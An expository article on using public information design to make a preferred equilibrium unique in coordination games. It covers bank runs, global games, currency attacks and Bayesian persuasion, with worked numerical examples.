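# Designing public information so that a coordination game has one equilibrium

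## Why the same game can have several equilibria

In a coordination game, each person gains more from an action the more other people take it. Examples are pulling money out of a shaky bank and investing in an industry that pays only if others invest too. Such games often have more than one equilibrium, meaning more than one pattern of behaviour in which each person does the best they can, given what everyone else does. Which pattern comes about can then depend on expectations alone. Information design studies how someone who controls what others learn can influence what they do. In coordination games, it asks whether that person can arrange public information so that the pattern she prefers is the only equilibrium. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024) proved in *Informational Puts* that she can come as close as she likes to the best result any information policy allows, provided that people can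 change their action only at scattered moments. She generally cannot do this with a single, one-time announcement.

The bank run is the standard example of a game with several equilibria. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig (1983) modelled a bank that lets people withdraw whenever they like and puts their money into projects that pay well only if they run to the end. For illustration, suppose the bank holds one unit of money per depositor, and its projects return 2 if completed but only 1 if stopped early. The bank promises 1.25 to anyone who withdraws early, and a fifth of the depositors actually need their money early.

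If only that fifth withdraws, the bank pays out 0.25 and the remaining 0.75 grows to 1.5. The four fifths who waited get 1.875 each, more than the 1.25 they would get by withdrawing, so nobody who can wait has a reason to leave. If everyone withdraws, the bank can pay only 80 percent of the queue even after stopping all its projects, and anyone who waits gets nothing. Depositors who expect everyone else to withdraw therefore withdraw too, and the run happens. A patient depositor prefers to wait if fewer than 60 percent of depositors withdraw and to run if more do.

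The bank is the same in both cases. Diamond and Dybvig attributed the run to a shift in expectations, "which could depend on almost anything". They deliberately made the bank's assets riskless. Dybvig explained in his Nobel lecture, *Multiple Equilibria* (2022), that everybody already knew a bank with bad assets can fail, and the point was that a sound one can fail too. He also recalled that economists of the time largely regarded multiple equilibria as a defect, since a model with several equilibria does not yield one prediction.

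Policy analysis is usually about how to shift a single equilibrium. When a game has several, the role of policy may instead be to "kill off" the bad outcome, as Olin Blog's *Reflections on the Diamond-Dybvig Model of Bank Runs* puts it. Diamond and Dybvig note in a footnote that an ordinary deposit contract makes the good outcome *an* equilibrium, which is a much weaker achievement than making it the *only* one.

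### A game with two actions

The bank has more moving parts than the argument needs. A simpler game will do, and it can serve for every later calculation. A large population, in which each person is too small to matter alone, chooses between joining a venture (action 1) and staying out (action 0). Write A for the share who join. The venture's prospects are good (θ = 1) or bad (θ = 0). The gain from joining, meaning the payoff from joining minus the payoff from staying out, is

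A + 2θ − 3/2.

The gain rises one for one with A. Economists call actions with this property strategic complements, a term that Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, credit to Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer. Games of this kind are called supermodular. With only two actions, the definition requires only that the gain from joining increase, in each state, with the share who join. Koh and colleagues give this condition for any number of states. The bank run doesn't quite meet it. Once more than 80 percent of the depositors are queuing, each extra person lowers everyone's chance of getting paid, and the advantage of running shrinks from 1.25 to 1. Milgrom and Roberts list bank runs among their examples, but only "in some specifications".

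Nobody in the population knows θ. Everyone holds the same public belief μ, the probability that the state is good (θ = 1), and it starts at 0.3. The expected gain from joining is therefore A + 2μ − 3/2.

If everyone expects everyone to join, then A = 1, the expected gain from joining is 2μ − 1/2, and joining is a best reply whenever μ is at least 1/4. If everyone expects nobody to join, then A = 0, the expected gain is 2μ − 3/2, and staying out is a best reply whenever μ is at most 3/4. When μ is between 1/4 and 3/4, everyone joining and nobody joining are therefore both equilibria. For example, at the starting belief of 0.3, a person who joins gains 0.1 in expectation if everyone else joins and loses 0.9 if nobody else does.

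There is another equilibrium in between. The expected gain from joining is zero when the share who join is A = 3/2 − 2μ, which is 0.9 at μ = 0.3. Everyone is then indifferent, so the population can split in that proportion.

| Public belief μ | Equilibrium shares who join |
|---|---|
| below 1/4 | 0 |
| between 1/4 and 3/4 | 0, 3/2 − 2μ, and 1 |
| above 3/4 | 1 |

The split at 0.9 is unstable. If 91 percent join, the gain from joining is +0.01 and the remaining 9 percent want to join too. If 89 percent join, the gain is −0.01 and everyone wants to leave. Dybvig compares this to a ball on a crest, which rolls away after a small push, whereas a ball at the bottom of a dip returns. More generally, Echenique and Edlin (2004) proved in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements* that equilibria in which players randomise are unstable under a broad class of learning processes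 when the complementarity is strict. The middle equilibrium is also odd because the share who join falls as the news gets better, from 0.9 at a belief of 0.3 to 0.1 at a belief of 0.7.

The unstable point still matters because it marks the border between the other two. At a belief of 0.3, full participation is an equilibrium, but any expected share below 0.9 sends participation to zero. A designer who relies on full participation therefore needs people to be quite confident that others will take part.

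### The dominant state

In the good state the gain from joining is A + 1/2, which is positive even when A = 0. A state in which joining is best even if nobody else joins is a dominant state. In the bad state the gain is A − 3/2, which is negative even when everybody joins, so not joining is always best. *Full Implementation in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Oyama, 2023) assumes dominance for both actions, as in this example. Koh and colleagues need it only for the action the designer favours.

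The game can have several equilibria even when the true state is dominant, meaning that each person would join alone if they knew it. People act on what they believe, so at a public belief of 0.3 they may all stay out. The dominant state rules out "none join" only when the public belief exceeds 3/4. Below that, "all join" and "none join" are both equilibria.

A dominant state, in which joining is best whatever others do, means that there is at least one belief at which people join regardless of what they expect of others. A chain of reasoning can start there. If people will surely join at a belief of 0.8, then someone at a lower belief who thinks the belief may soon reach 0.8 has a reason to join now. Suppose instead that the gain were A + θ − 3/2, so that good prospects were worth only half as much and no state was dominant for joining. In the good state, each person would gain 1/2 if everyone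 joined, but a lone joiner would lose 1/2. "None join" would then be an equilibrium at every belief from 0 to 1, since a person who expects no one else to join would lose by joining in either state. Neither public announcements nor private messages could remove it. Every proof of uniqueness in this field relies on a starting point of this kind, including those for the global games of Carlsson, van Damme, Morris and Shin, in which slightly noisy private signals pick out one equilibrium.

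### The largest and smallest equilibrium

The example has three equilibria, and richer games may have many more. But a game with strategic complements always has a largest equilibrium, with the most people joining, and a smallest one, with the fewest. Every other equilibrium lies between these two, which makes the designer's job much easier.

Milgrom and Roberts prove that a largest and a smallest equilibrium exist, using a procedure that is easy to follow when there are only two actions. It starts by assuming that everyone joins and removes anyone who would refuse even then. These people don't join in any equilibrium, because no equilibrium has a larger share of people joining. Removing them lowers the expected share, which may lead others to refuse, so the step is repeated. The share can only fall, so it settles at a level where everyone remaining wants to join and everyone removed wants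 to stay out. This is an equilibrium, and it is the largest one because the procedure only removes people who would refuse when the expected share is at least as high as in any equilibrium. Starting with no one and repeatedly adding whoever would join gives the smallest equilibrium in the same way.

Milgrom and Roberts show that the largest and smallest equilibria also bound everything players could do if each is rational and counts on the others to be rational, and that a wide range of learning processes ends up within these bounds. Echenique (2003), in *Mixed equilibria in games of strategic complementarities*, found that when each player's choice runs along a single scale, the largest and smallest equilibria are in pure strategies even when mixed equilibria are counted, so randomising does not widen the bounds.

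The result is more useful when the bounds are closer together, but Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that the bounds can include every strategy in the game. This happens in the worked example at μ = 0.3. If everyone starts in, everyone wants to stay in, and if everyone starts out, everyone wants to stay out. Both procedures therefore stop immediately, and the theory rules out no strategies.

A small change to the example shows how reasoning in rounds can eliminate an equilibrium. Suppose the public belief is 0.72, a little under the threshold of 3/4, and a tenth of the population are enthusiasts whose cost of joining is 1.3 instead of 1.5. An enthusiast who expects to be alone gains 1.44 − 1.3 = 0.14, so the enthusiasts join regardless. Everyone else now knows that at least a tenth will join, so they gain at least 0.1 + 1.44 − 1.5 = 0.04 and join too. Full participation is the only equilibrium,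 even though nine people in ten would lose by joining alone. Without the enthusiasts, "none join" would also be an equilibrium at 0.72. This kind of reasoning, in which participation spreads round by round from a group who join no matter what, is called a contagion argument.

A designer who wants people to join needs to check only the smallest equilibrium, because if everyone joins in that one, everyone joins in all of them. Milgrom and Roberts prove that the largest and smallest equilibria never fall when a change in some parameter raises everyone's gain from the higher action. In the example, that parameter is the public belief. As good news raises it, the largest equilibrium jumps from nobody joining to everybody joining at 1/4, and the smallest does so at 3/4. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, add that a unique equilibrium is also globally stable, so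 people who start somewhere else and keep adjusting to one another end up there.

The game can have several equilibria because of complementarity, which means that each player gains more from joining the venture when more others join. Suppose instead that the venture were a road, on which each extra driver makes the trip worse, and that the gain from driving were 2μ − A, where μ is the belief and A is the share of people who drive. At a belief of 0.3, the only equilibrium share is 0.6, because people gain from driving when the share is lower and lose when it is higher. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (2025) shows that in congestion games like this a designer can make the outcome she aims for hold in every equilibrium.

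### What a designer of information can do

The designer is whoever controls the public information and wants as many people as possible to join. She might be a central bank, a regulator who publishes stress tests, or the promoter of a new technology. Full participation may not be best for the players, and the worked example leaves that question open because it specifies only the *difference* between the payoffs from joining and staying out. If staying out always pays zero, everyone prefers full participation at a belief of 0.3, where each person gets 0.1. If staying out instead pays 1 − A, and the payoff from joining rises by the same amount, the gain from joining and the equilibria are unchanged, but each person now gets 1 if nobody joins and 0.1 if everybody does. Milgrom and Roberts show that when each player's payoff rises with what the others do, the largest equilibrium is the best for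 all. In an arms race, where each side loses as the other arms, the largest equilibrium is the worst for all.

A designer with money could change the gains directly. Vives and Vravosinos describe a scheme from the literature on contracts in which the designer ranks people and pays each one just enough that they would join even if only those ahead of them did. At a belief of 0.3, the first person needs 0.9, a person with a tenth of the population ahead of her needs 0.8, and the payments reach zero nine tenths of the way down the ranking. The payments average 0.405 per person. No payment is needed to make full participation one equilibrium among several, so all of this money goes to ruling out the others.

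A conditional guarantee is much cheaper. The designer can promise to cover each joiner's loss if participation falls short of 0.9, and to pay each joiner a tiny bonus regardless. Joining is then safe whatever others do, so everyone joins and she pays only the bonus. Deposit insurance works the same way, and Dybvig thought it the most effective policy against runs, as long as people believe that the insurer will pay.

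A designer of information has no such budget. She can change what people believe about θ, but not the payoffs in each state. Her announcement may lead the public to any of several beliefs, but the average of those beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the prior of 0.3. Otherwise people would know in advance which way the news was going to move their beliefs, and would have changed them already. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, based their theory of persuasion on this condition and on the observation that Bayes's rule imposes no other restriction, so any distribution of beliefs with the right average is feasible.

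Suppose she wants the belief to rise to 0.6 with probability 1/4 and fall to 0.2 with probability 3/4. The average is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3, which equals the current belief, so the plan is allowed. She can carry it out with a test that returns "encouraging" with probability 1/2 if the state is good and 1/7 if it is bad. The probability of an encouraging result is then 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.25, and 0.15 of that 0.25 comes from the good state, which makes the new belief 0.6. She cannot raise the belief to 0.8 for certain. By the same rule, the expected future belief always equals the present one, whatever sequence of announcements she has planned.

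The averaging rule means that information can hurt her, as the test just described does. At 0.6, "none join" is still an equilibrium, so good news does not guarantee that anyone joins. At 0.2, "all join" is no longer an equilibrium, so bad news rules out the outcome she wanted. If she had kept quiet, full participation would have remained possible.

### What she can hope for and what she can guarantee

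How good a policy is depends on which equilibrium people settle on. According to *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024), information design usually assumes that the designer can choose the equilibrium, an approach also called partial implementation. The best-case value is the most she can get under that assumption. The cautious alternative, adversarial selection, assumes that people settle on the equilibrium she likes least, and the worst-case value is the most she can get under that assumption. For a designer who wants participation, the hopeful assumption always picks the largest equilibrium and the cautious one always picks the smallest, as *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* (2024) proves for supermodular games in general. The multiplicity gap is the best-case value minus the worst-case value.

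Each of the two values has its own best policy. If the designer's payoff is the share of players who join, the best-case policy at a belief of 0.3 is silence, because full participation is already an equilibrium and gives her the maximum payoff of 1. Under adversarial selection, silence gives her 0. She can do better with announcements that sometimes push the belief above 3/4, but the averaging rule limits how often this can happen, so a gap between the two values remains.

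The designer can usually get as close as she likes to the worst-case value but cannot reach it. At a belief of exactly 3/4, a person who expects no one else to join is indifferent, so "none join" is still an equilibrium. The designer therefore has to aim for a belief slightly above 3/4, and there is always a closer one that would also work.

*Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) works out the best policy for a designer who expects players to play the smallest equilibrium of a one-shot game and can send them private signals. Koh and colleagues point out that a gap generically remains in one-shot games even when the designer can use private signals.

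A designer has to start by writing down the game, because its payoffs determine the thresholds of 1/4 and 3/4, which she can't change. Then she computes the best case, because no guarantee can exceed it. At 0.3 the calculation takes one line. Finding what she can guarantee is harder, because she has to work out the smallest equilibrium under every announcement she might make and check whether private signals would improve on a public one. If the guarantee still falls short and people move at different times, she can build a policy that tracks participation and responds to it. Finally, she has to test her design by searching for an equilibrium she overlooked, asking whether she would still want to make each promised announcement when the time came, and changing the assumptions about who moves when and who else supplies news.

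## How global games select an equilibrium

At a belief of 0.3, full participation and no participation are both equilibria because everyone holds that belief in common, so each person can be certain that the others see the venture exactly as she does. In practice people receive slightly different information, and when nobody designs that information, these small private differences can leave only one equilibrium. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied this situation in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. In a global game, chance picks the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small error.

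### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), *The Electronic Mail Game*, gives an earlier example of how much can depend on a small gap in what people know about one another. Two players each choose a safe or a risky action. The risky action yields a gain only if conditions are good and both players choose it, and a player who takes it alone loses more than each would gain if both took it. Conditions are more likely to be bad than good, and only the first player learns which. If they are good, her computer sends a message to the second player's computer, and the two computers then automatically confirm each message they receive until one is lost. Each message has the same small probability of being lost.

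Suppose the first player plays safe when she knows that conditions are bad. If the second player has received no message, he thinks conditions are probably bad, so he plays safe too. If the first player's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either the message or its confirmation got lost. The message is slightly more likely to be the one lost, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. She thinks it more likely than not that the second player has heard nothing and will play safe, so she also plays safe. The same argument applies to a second player who has received only one message, and then to every longer exchange. After fifty confirmations, both players know that conditions are good, each knows that the other knows it, and so on through many layers, yet both still play safe. If the good conditions were common knowledge, meaning that these layers never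 ended, taking the risk together would be an equilibrium.

### Deleting strategies from both ends

For private signals to have a similar effect, the worked example needs a fundamental that can lie anywhere on a scale, as in a global game. The state in that example is either good or bad, so a person with an almost exact signal would learn which and then have a dominant action. Let y be the quality of the venture, and let the gain from joining be A + y, where A is still the share who join. Joining is dominant when y is above 0, and staying out is dominant when y is below −1. In between, if everyone knew y exactly, "all join" and "none join" would both be equilibria.

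A venture of known quality y gives the same gain as an uncertain venture at public belief μ when y = 2μ − 3/2. The belief thresholds of 3/4 and 1/4 therefore correspond to y = 0 and y = −1, and the starting belief of 0.3 corresponds to y = −0.9.

Each person now sees a private signal x, equal to y plus an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The errors are independent across people. Suppose that before seeing her signal, each person thought all values of y over a wide range were equally likely. After seeing it, she thinks y is equally likely to be anywhere within 0.1 of x, so her best estimate of y is x.

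A person whose signal is above 0 expects to gain from joining even if nobody else does, so she joins. Everyone can work this out. Someone with a signal of −0.1 would stay out if she expected to be alone, but she knows that each other person has a one-in-eight chance of a signal above 0, so she expects at least an eighth of the population to join. Her expected gain is at least 0.125 − 0.1 = 0.025, so she joins too. This widens the range of signals at which people certainly join, which gives people with slightly lower signals a reason to join, and so on. The same reasoning works upwards from signals below −1, at which people stay out whatever the others do.

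| Round | Certain to join if the signal is above | Certain to stay out if the signal is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.107 | −0.893 |
| 3 | −0.186 | −0.814 |
| 4 | −0.245 | −0.755 |
| 5 | −0.292 | −0.708 |
| 6 | −0.330 | −0.670 |
| Limit | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each round closes about a fifth of the remaining distance to −1/2 at first, and closer to a sixth later. The upper border can't stop before −1/2. A person whose signal is exactly on the border expects half of the others to have higher signals and therefore to join, so her expected gain is at least 1/2 plus her signal. As long as that is positive, she and people just below her want to join, and the border moves down. By the same argument, the lower border rises to −1/2. The only strategy left is to join if your signal is above −1/2 and stay out if it is below.

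Smaller errors slow the process but don't change where it ends. If the errors were at most 0.01, the upper border would move by 0.016 in the second round instead of 0.107, but it would still end at −1/2.

The cutoff of −1/2 corresponds to a public belief of μ = 1/2, halfway between the two dominance thresholds. The starting belief of 0.3 corresponds to y = −0.9, where every signal lies between −1 and −0.8. The fourth round already rules out joining at all of these signals, so everyone stays out.

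Near the cutoff, some people join and others don't. At y = −0.45, for example, signals range from −0.55 to −0.35 and three quarters of the population join. Participation rises with quality, unlike in the unstable middle equilibrium under a common belief.

### Why the marginal person thinks every share equally likely

A person whose signal is exactly at the cutoff doesn't know whether it is high or low compared with other people's. If y is 0.1 above her signal, everyone else has a higher signal and joins, and if y is 0.1 below it, nobody does. She thinks all values of y in between are equally likely, so she also thinks every participation share from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

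Morris and Shin's survey *Global Games* (2000) shows that a person with a flat prior believes the share of people with higher signals is uniformly distributed, even if the error isn't uniform. The signal is x = y + σε, where y is quality, σ measures the size of the error and F is the cumulative distribution of ε. At quality y, the share of people with signals above x is 1 − F((x − y)/σ). For any z between 0 and 1, that share is below z exactly when y is below x − σF⁻¹(1 − z), which is the same as ε being above F⁻¹(1 − z). Given the flat prior, a person with signal x assigns this event the probability 1 − (1 − z) = z, so their belief about the share is uniform.

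The expected gain at a cutoff k is therefore the average of A + k over all shares A from 0 to 1, which is 1/2 + k. It is zero only at k = −1/2. The best action under this uniform belief is the risk-dominant one, which Morris and Shin call Laplacian because Laplace proposed treating unknown events as equally likely.

They point out that a person can reach the equilibrium choice without reasoning through any rounds. She estimates y from her signal, assumes that every participation share is equally likely, and picks the better action. Her assumption is wrong when her signal is away from the cutoff. If her signal is −0.2 and errors are at most 0.1, nobody else's signal can be below −0.4, so everyone joins in equilibrium and she badly underestimates participation. But her assumption still leads her to join, which is the right choice.

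The flat prior is a simplifying assumption. Any prior with a continuous, positive density is nearly flat over a short enough interval, so the cutoff still tends to −1/2 as the errors shrink.

As in the electronic mail game, the players never have common knowledge that staying out is not dominant. With errors of at most 0.1, someone with a signal of −0.65 knows that y is above −1, so that staying out is not dominant. She also knows that everyone else knows this, since nobody's signal can be below −0.85. She can't be sure that everyone knows that everyone knows it, which would take a signal of at least −0.5. More precise signals add further layers of knowledge, but for any positive error the number of layers is finite, and the contagion from below −1 can reach her.

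### Two players and risk dominance

Carlsson and van Damme's result covers games with two players and two actions, where the players' payoffs may differ. Each player has a threshold, the lowest probability of the other joining at which she is willing to join. When both thresholds lie between 0 and 1, "both join" and "neither joins" are both equilibria. Joining is risk-dominant, in Harsanyi and Selten's sense, if the two thresholds add up to less than 1. Carlsson and van Damme showed that as the errors vanish, deleting dominated strategies in rounds leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium.

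The two-player version of the worked example has the same cutoff as the large-population version. At y = −0.9, a player who joins gains 0.1 if the other joins and loses 0.9 if not, so each needs to be 90 percent confident that the other will join. These two confidence levels add up to 1.8, which is more than 1, so staying out is selected. The cutoff is y = −1/2, where they add up to exactly 1. When the players differ, one player's willingness to join can make up for the other's caution. If one needs 30 percent confidence and the other 60, the sum is 0.9 and both join, even though the second player would refuse at even odds.

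The lecture slides *Global Games* (Oyama 2024) include a short proof that shows why the sum matters. Suppose each player joins when her signal is above her own cutoff. A player whose signal is exactly at her cutoff is indifferent, so the probability she gives to the other joining must equal her p. With a flat prior, beliefs depend only on the difference between the two signals. One player's probability is the chance that this difference is above a certain number, and the other's is the chance that it is below the same number. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the two values of p at the cutoffs must too. As the signal errors shrink, both cutoffs converge to the one value of the fundamental at which the two values of p add up to 1.

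### Currency attacks

The argument became widely used in economics through a model of speculators attacking a fixed exchange rate. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) starts from a puzzle about the timing of such attacks. By most accounts, Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism had been vulnerable for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own. A theory with several equilibria can explain why an attack was possible throughout, but not why it came when it did.

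In the model, the strength of the economy is a number θ between 0 and 1, unrelated to the θ used earlier for the good and bad states of the venture. Each of many speculators can sell one unit of the currency at a cost t. If the government gives up the fixed rate, a seller earns the fall in the currency, which is smaller when the economy is stronger. If the government holds on, the seller loses t. The government defends the rate when the value of doing so, which is fixed, exceeds the cost, which rises with the share of speculators who attack and falls with θ. In a very weak economy, it gives up even if nobody attacks. In a very strong one, the currency would fall too little to cover t. In between, the currency is "ripe for attack", meaning that both an attack and no attack would be equilibria if everyone knew θ.

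Morris and Shin then gave each speculator a signal within a small distance of θ and proved that there is a single threshold, θ*. In every equilibrium, the government gives up the rate if θ is at or below θ* and keeps it otherwise. They first show that a speculator gains more from attacking when others attack at more signals. They then show that if everyone attacks below some cutoff, a speculator whose signal equals the cutoff gains less from attacking as the cutoff rises. Her gain is positive when the cutoff is very low and negative when it is very high, so it is zero at only one cutoff. The first step then rules out every other strategy.

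Morris and Shin's formula for θ* when speculators' signals have tiny errors was wrong, however. They assumed the marginal speculator thinks the attack equally likely to succeed or fail, which puts the threshold where the reward R from a successful attack equals 2t, twice the cost of attacking. Heinemann (2000) pointed out in a comment on their paper that the probability of success depends on the share a of speculators the attack needs. If the marginal speculator thinks every share of attackers equally likely, she gives success the probability 1 − a. The threshold is therefore where (1 − a)R = t, which matches the original formula only if a is 1/2.

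The correction can reverse the predicted outcome. Suppose an attack costs t, the reward is 3t, and success needs 80 percent of speculators. The original formula predicts that the currency falls, since 3t is more than 2t, but the corrected one predicts that it survives, since a one-in-five chance of 3t is worth only 0.6t, less than the cost. Morris and Shin had concluded that direct capital controls do little when speculators are well informed. Heinemann showed that controls do work in that case, because they raise the share of speculators that an attack needs. Morris and Shin adopted the corrected condition in a later survey and credited him.

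### When the noise decides

In the worked example, which has two actions and identical players, tiny errors leave one equilibrium, and it is the same for every distribution of the errors. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, showed that tiny errors also leave one equilibrium with any number of players and actions, but in these richer games the selected equilibrium may depend on how the errors are distributed.

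The proof of uniqueness compares the largest and smallest strategies that survive deletion. If they differ, the smallest can be shifted toward lower signals by some distance d > 0 until it lies on or above the largest everywhere and touches it at one signal, x. A player with signal x who faces the largest strategy then chooses the same action as a player with signal x + d who faces the smallest. But the second player expects at least as much participation as the first, because beliefs about how far others' signals lie from one's own are the same at every signal, and she has a better fundamental. She would therefore choose a strictly higher action, which is a contradiction, so the two strategies must coincide.

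Whether the errors affect which equilibrium is selected depends on the size and symmetry of the game. Oyama's slides reproduce a classification by Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann. In symmetric games, the selection never depends on the errors if each player has two actions, however many players there are, or if there are two players with three actions each. It can depend on them if there are two players with four actions each, or three players with three actions each. In asymmetric games, it can depend on them with only three players and two actions each.

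*Global Game Selections in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2023) works out a case with three players in a ring. For illustration, suppose joining costs 1.5. A player gets nothing from joining alone, 1 if only her left-hand neighbour also joins, 2 if only her right-hand neighbour does, and 3 if both do. "All join" and "none join" are both equilibria. Suppose the players join one at a time, from the highest signal to the lowest, and each is equally likely to come first. If the errors in their signals tend to produce an order in which the second player to join already has her right-hand neighbour in, a player's average benefit is (0 + 2 + 3)/3 = 1.67, which exceeds the cost, so everyone joins. If the errors tend to produce the opposite order, the average is (0 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1.33, and nobody joins. In this game, an outsider who knew the payoffs but not how the errors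 were distributed could not predict the outcome, however small the errors were.

### What uniqueness depends on

Deletion from both ends requires a region at one end where joining is dominant and a region at the other where staying out is dominant. These regions can be far from the actual fundamental and very unlikely, as long as people consider them possible. Private signals must also be precise relative to public information, since a sufficiently informative public signal can bring back multiple equilibria.

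Selecting one equilibrium also requires that people find it hard to tell nearby fundamentals apart. Suppose everyone could learn exactly whether y is above −0.7 and nothing else. Joining only when it is would then be an equilibrium, because just above −0.7 everyone joins and gains about 0.3, while just below it nobody joins and a lone joiner would lose about 0.7. The same would hold for any other dividing line between −1 and 0. Morris and Yang (2016), in *Coordination and Continuous Choice*, let players choose what to learn and pay for it. They found a unique equilibrium when close states are sufficiently harder to distinguish than distant ones, and several when they aren't. They also cite an objection by Weinstein and Yildiz, who argued that the selection relies on relaxing common knowledge through noisy signals of payoffs and fails under other small departures from common knowledge. Morris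 and Yang reply that people who choose their own information may have good reason to end up with signals of the required kind.

Even where the selection is secure, the selected equilibrium can be bad for the players. If staying out pays zero, everyone would be better off joining together whenever y is above −1, but people join only when y is above −1/2. Just below the cutoff, each person forgoes a gain of almost 1/2. If staying out instead pays 1 − A and the gain from joining is unchanged, the cutoff is still −1/2, but people now join too often. When y is between −1/2 and 0, everyone joins and gets less than the 1 they would each have had if nobody joined. Both problems arise because the selection depends only on each person's own gain from joining, not on how her choice affects the others.

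Letting players talk before they choose may help. Morris and Shin's survey considers two players who can announce their signals before choosing, and adds a small payoff to each player when the other joins. If that payoff is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth and then join exactly when it is efficient. If it is positive, each player wants the other to join even when she doesn't plan to join herself, so her encouragement isn't credible and truthful announcements can't lead to the efficient outcome.

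## One public announcement: the best guarantee and the gap that remains

A designer who speaks to the public chooses what people learn, whereas nobody chooses the private signals in a global game. Her simplest option is to make one announcement before anyone acts. In the worked example, everyone starts with the same belief of 0.3 that the state is good. The designer picks a test and promises to publish its result. People learn only what she announces, so they still share one belief when they decide whether to join.

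### Splitting the belief

Because the averaging rule is the only limit on what a test can do, the designer can start with the beliefs she wants and work back to the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the chance of a result in a given state equals the probability people should assign to that state after seeing the result, times the overall chance of the result, divided by the prior probability of the state. Choosing a test therefore means splitting the belief of 0.3 into higher and lower ones and working out how many people join at each.

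Kamenica and Gentzkow developed the method for a single listener. It also works for a group that receives only public information, because we can work out what the group does at each shared belief. In the worked example, everyone joins when the shared belief is at least 1/4 in the best case, but only when it is above 3/4 in the worst case.

Silence leaves the belief at 0.3 and therefore guarantees nothing. Full disclosure moves the belief to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 with probability 0.7. The game has only one equilibrium at each of these beliefs, so full disclosure guarantees full participation with probability 0.3, whatever people expect of one another.

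The designer can do better than full disclosure because she only needs to raise the belief to just above 3/4, and a smaller rise can happen more often than a rise to 1. If the belief ends up above 3/4 with probability p, those outcomes alone contribute more than 3p/4 to the average belief, which is 0.3, so p must be less than 0.4. The same limit applies to a finer grading scale or a series of announcements before people act.

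She can get as close to 0.4 as she likes with a test that has two results. By the formula, a venture passes with probability 0.75 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 1 in the good state and 0.25 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 1/7 in the bad one. A pass has to raise the belief above 3/4, not just to it, so bad ventures must pass slightly less than 1/7 of the time. If they pass 13 percent of the time, a pass has probability 0.391 and raises the belief to 0.767, at which everyone joins in every equilibrium. A fail proves that the state is bad, and nobody joins.

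| Announcement | Chance that everyone joins, best case | Chance that everyone joins, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Test that lifts the belief just above 3/4 | just under 0.4 | just under 0.4 |

The best-case value is 1 and the worst-case value is 0.4, so the multiplicity gap is 0.6. The gap depends on the starting belief μ. The worst-case value is 4μ/3 for μ up to 3/4, while the best-case value is 4μ for μ up to 1/4 and 1 above that. The gap is therefore widest at μ = 1/4, where it is 2/3, and it closes at μ = 3/4.

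These formulas come from what Kamenica and Gentzkow call the concave closure. The plot of participation against the belief is flat at 0 and jumps to 1 at the threshold. The concave closure is the lowest curve that lies on or above this plot and never bends upwards. Its height at the starting belief is the most that any test can achieve. In the worst case, the curve is a straight line from the origin to the point where the belief is 3/4 and participation is 1, so its height at a belief of 0.3 is 0.4.

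In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant who is guilty with probability 0.3, the same starting probability as in the coordination game. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the best investigation leads to a conviction 60 percent of the time. The designer in the coordination game manages only 40 percent because her threshold is 3/4 instead of 1/2. The prosecutor's best investigation exists because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge convicts, but the designer can't count on indifferent people to join.

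The designer's best test can be worse for the players than full disclosure. If the payoff from staying out is zero, each person expects 0.45 under full disclosure, since she gains 1.5 in the good state and nothing in the bad one. The test that lets some bad ventures through gives her an expected 0.4, because she sometimes joins a bad venture and loses 0.5.

All this relies on the designer publishing every result, including the fails. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where that is realistic. Prosecutors, for example, must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register drug trials before starting them.

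### A stress test for investors who already know something

Investors usually know something about a bank before its regulator announces anything. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, studied a public announcement to people who hold private information that the designer does not control. In their leading example, a bank has strength s and survives if A, the share of investors who lend to it, exceeds 1 − s. The bank defaults even if everyone lends when s is 0 or less, and survives even if nobody lends when s is above 1. In between, the outcome depends on how many investors lend. Those who lend gain if the bank survives and lose if it defaults.

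Each investor has a noisy private signal of s. The regulator commits in advance to a rule that links the bank's strength to what she announces, and assumes investors will respond in the way that is worst for her. That response is again the smallest equilibrium, found by starting with nobody lending and adding, in each round, the investors who would lend given who is already lending.

A numerical example shows how much difference private information makes. Suppose lending gains 0.2 if the bank survives and loses 0.8 if it defaults, so an investor lends only if she thinks survival is more than 80 percent likely. Before any information arrives, the bank's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 3. When investors have private signals, each signal's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The table shows which banks survive the investors' worst response.

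| | No test | Best test with a single pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| No private signals | strength above 1 | strength above 0.5 |
| Private signals | strength above 0.8 | strength above 0.76 |

Without private signals, each investor lends only if they would do so even if nobody else did. Only two fifths of all possible banks have a strength above 1, so without a test nobody lends. If the regulator passes every bank above 0.5, four fifths of the banks that pass have a strength above 1, and lending is just worth the risk. This pools weaker banks with strong ones, just as the designer lets some bad ventures pass.

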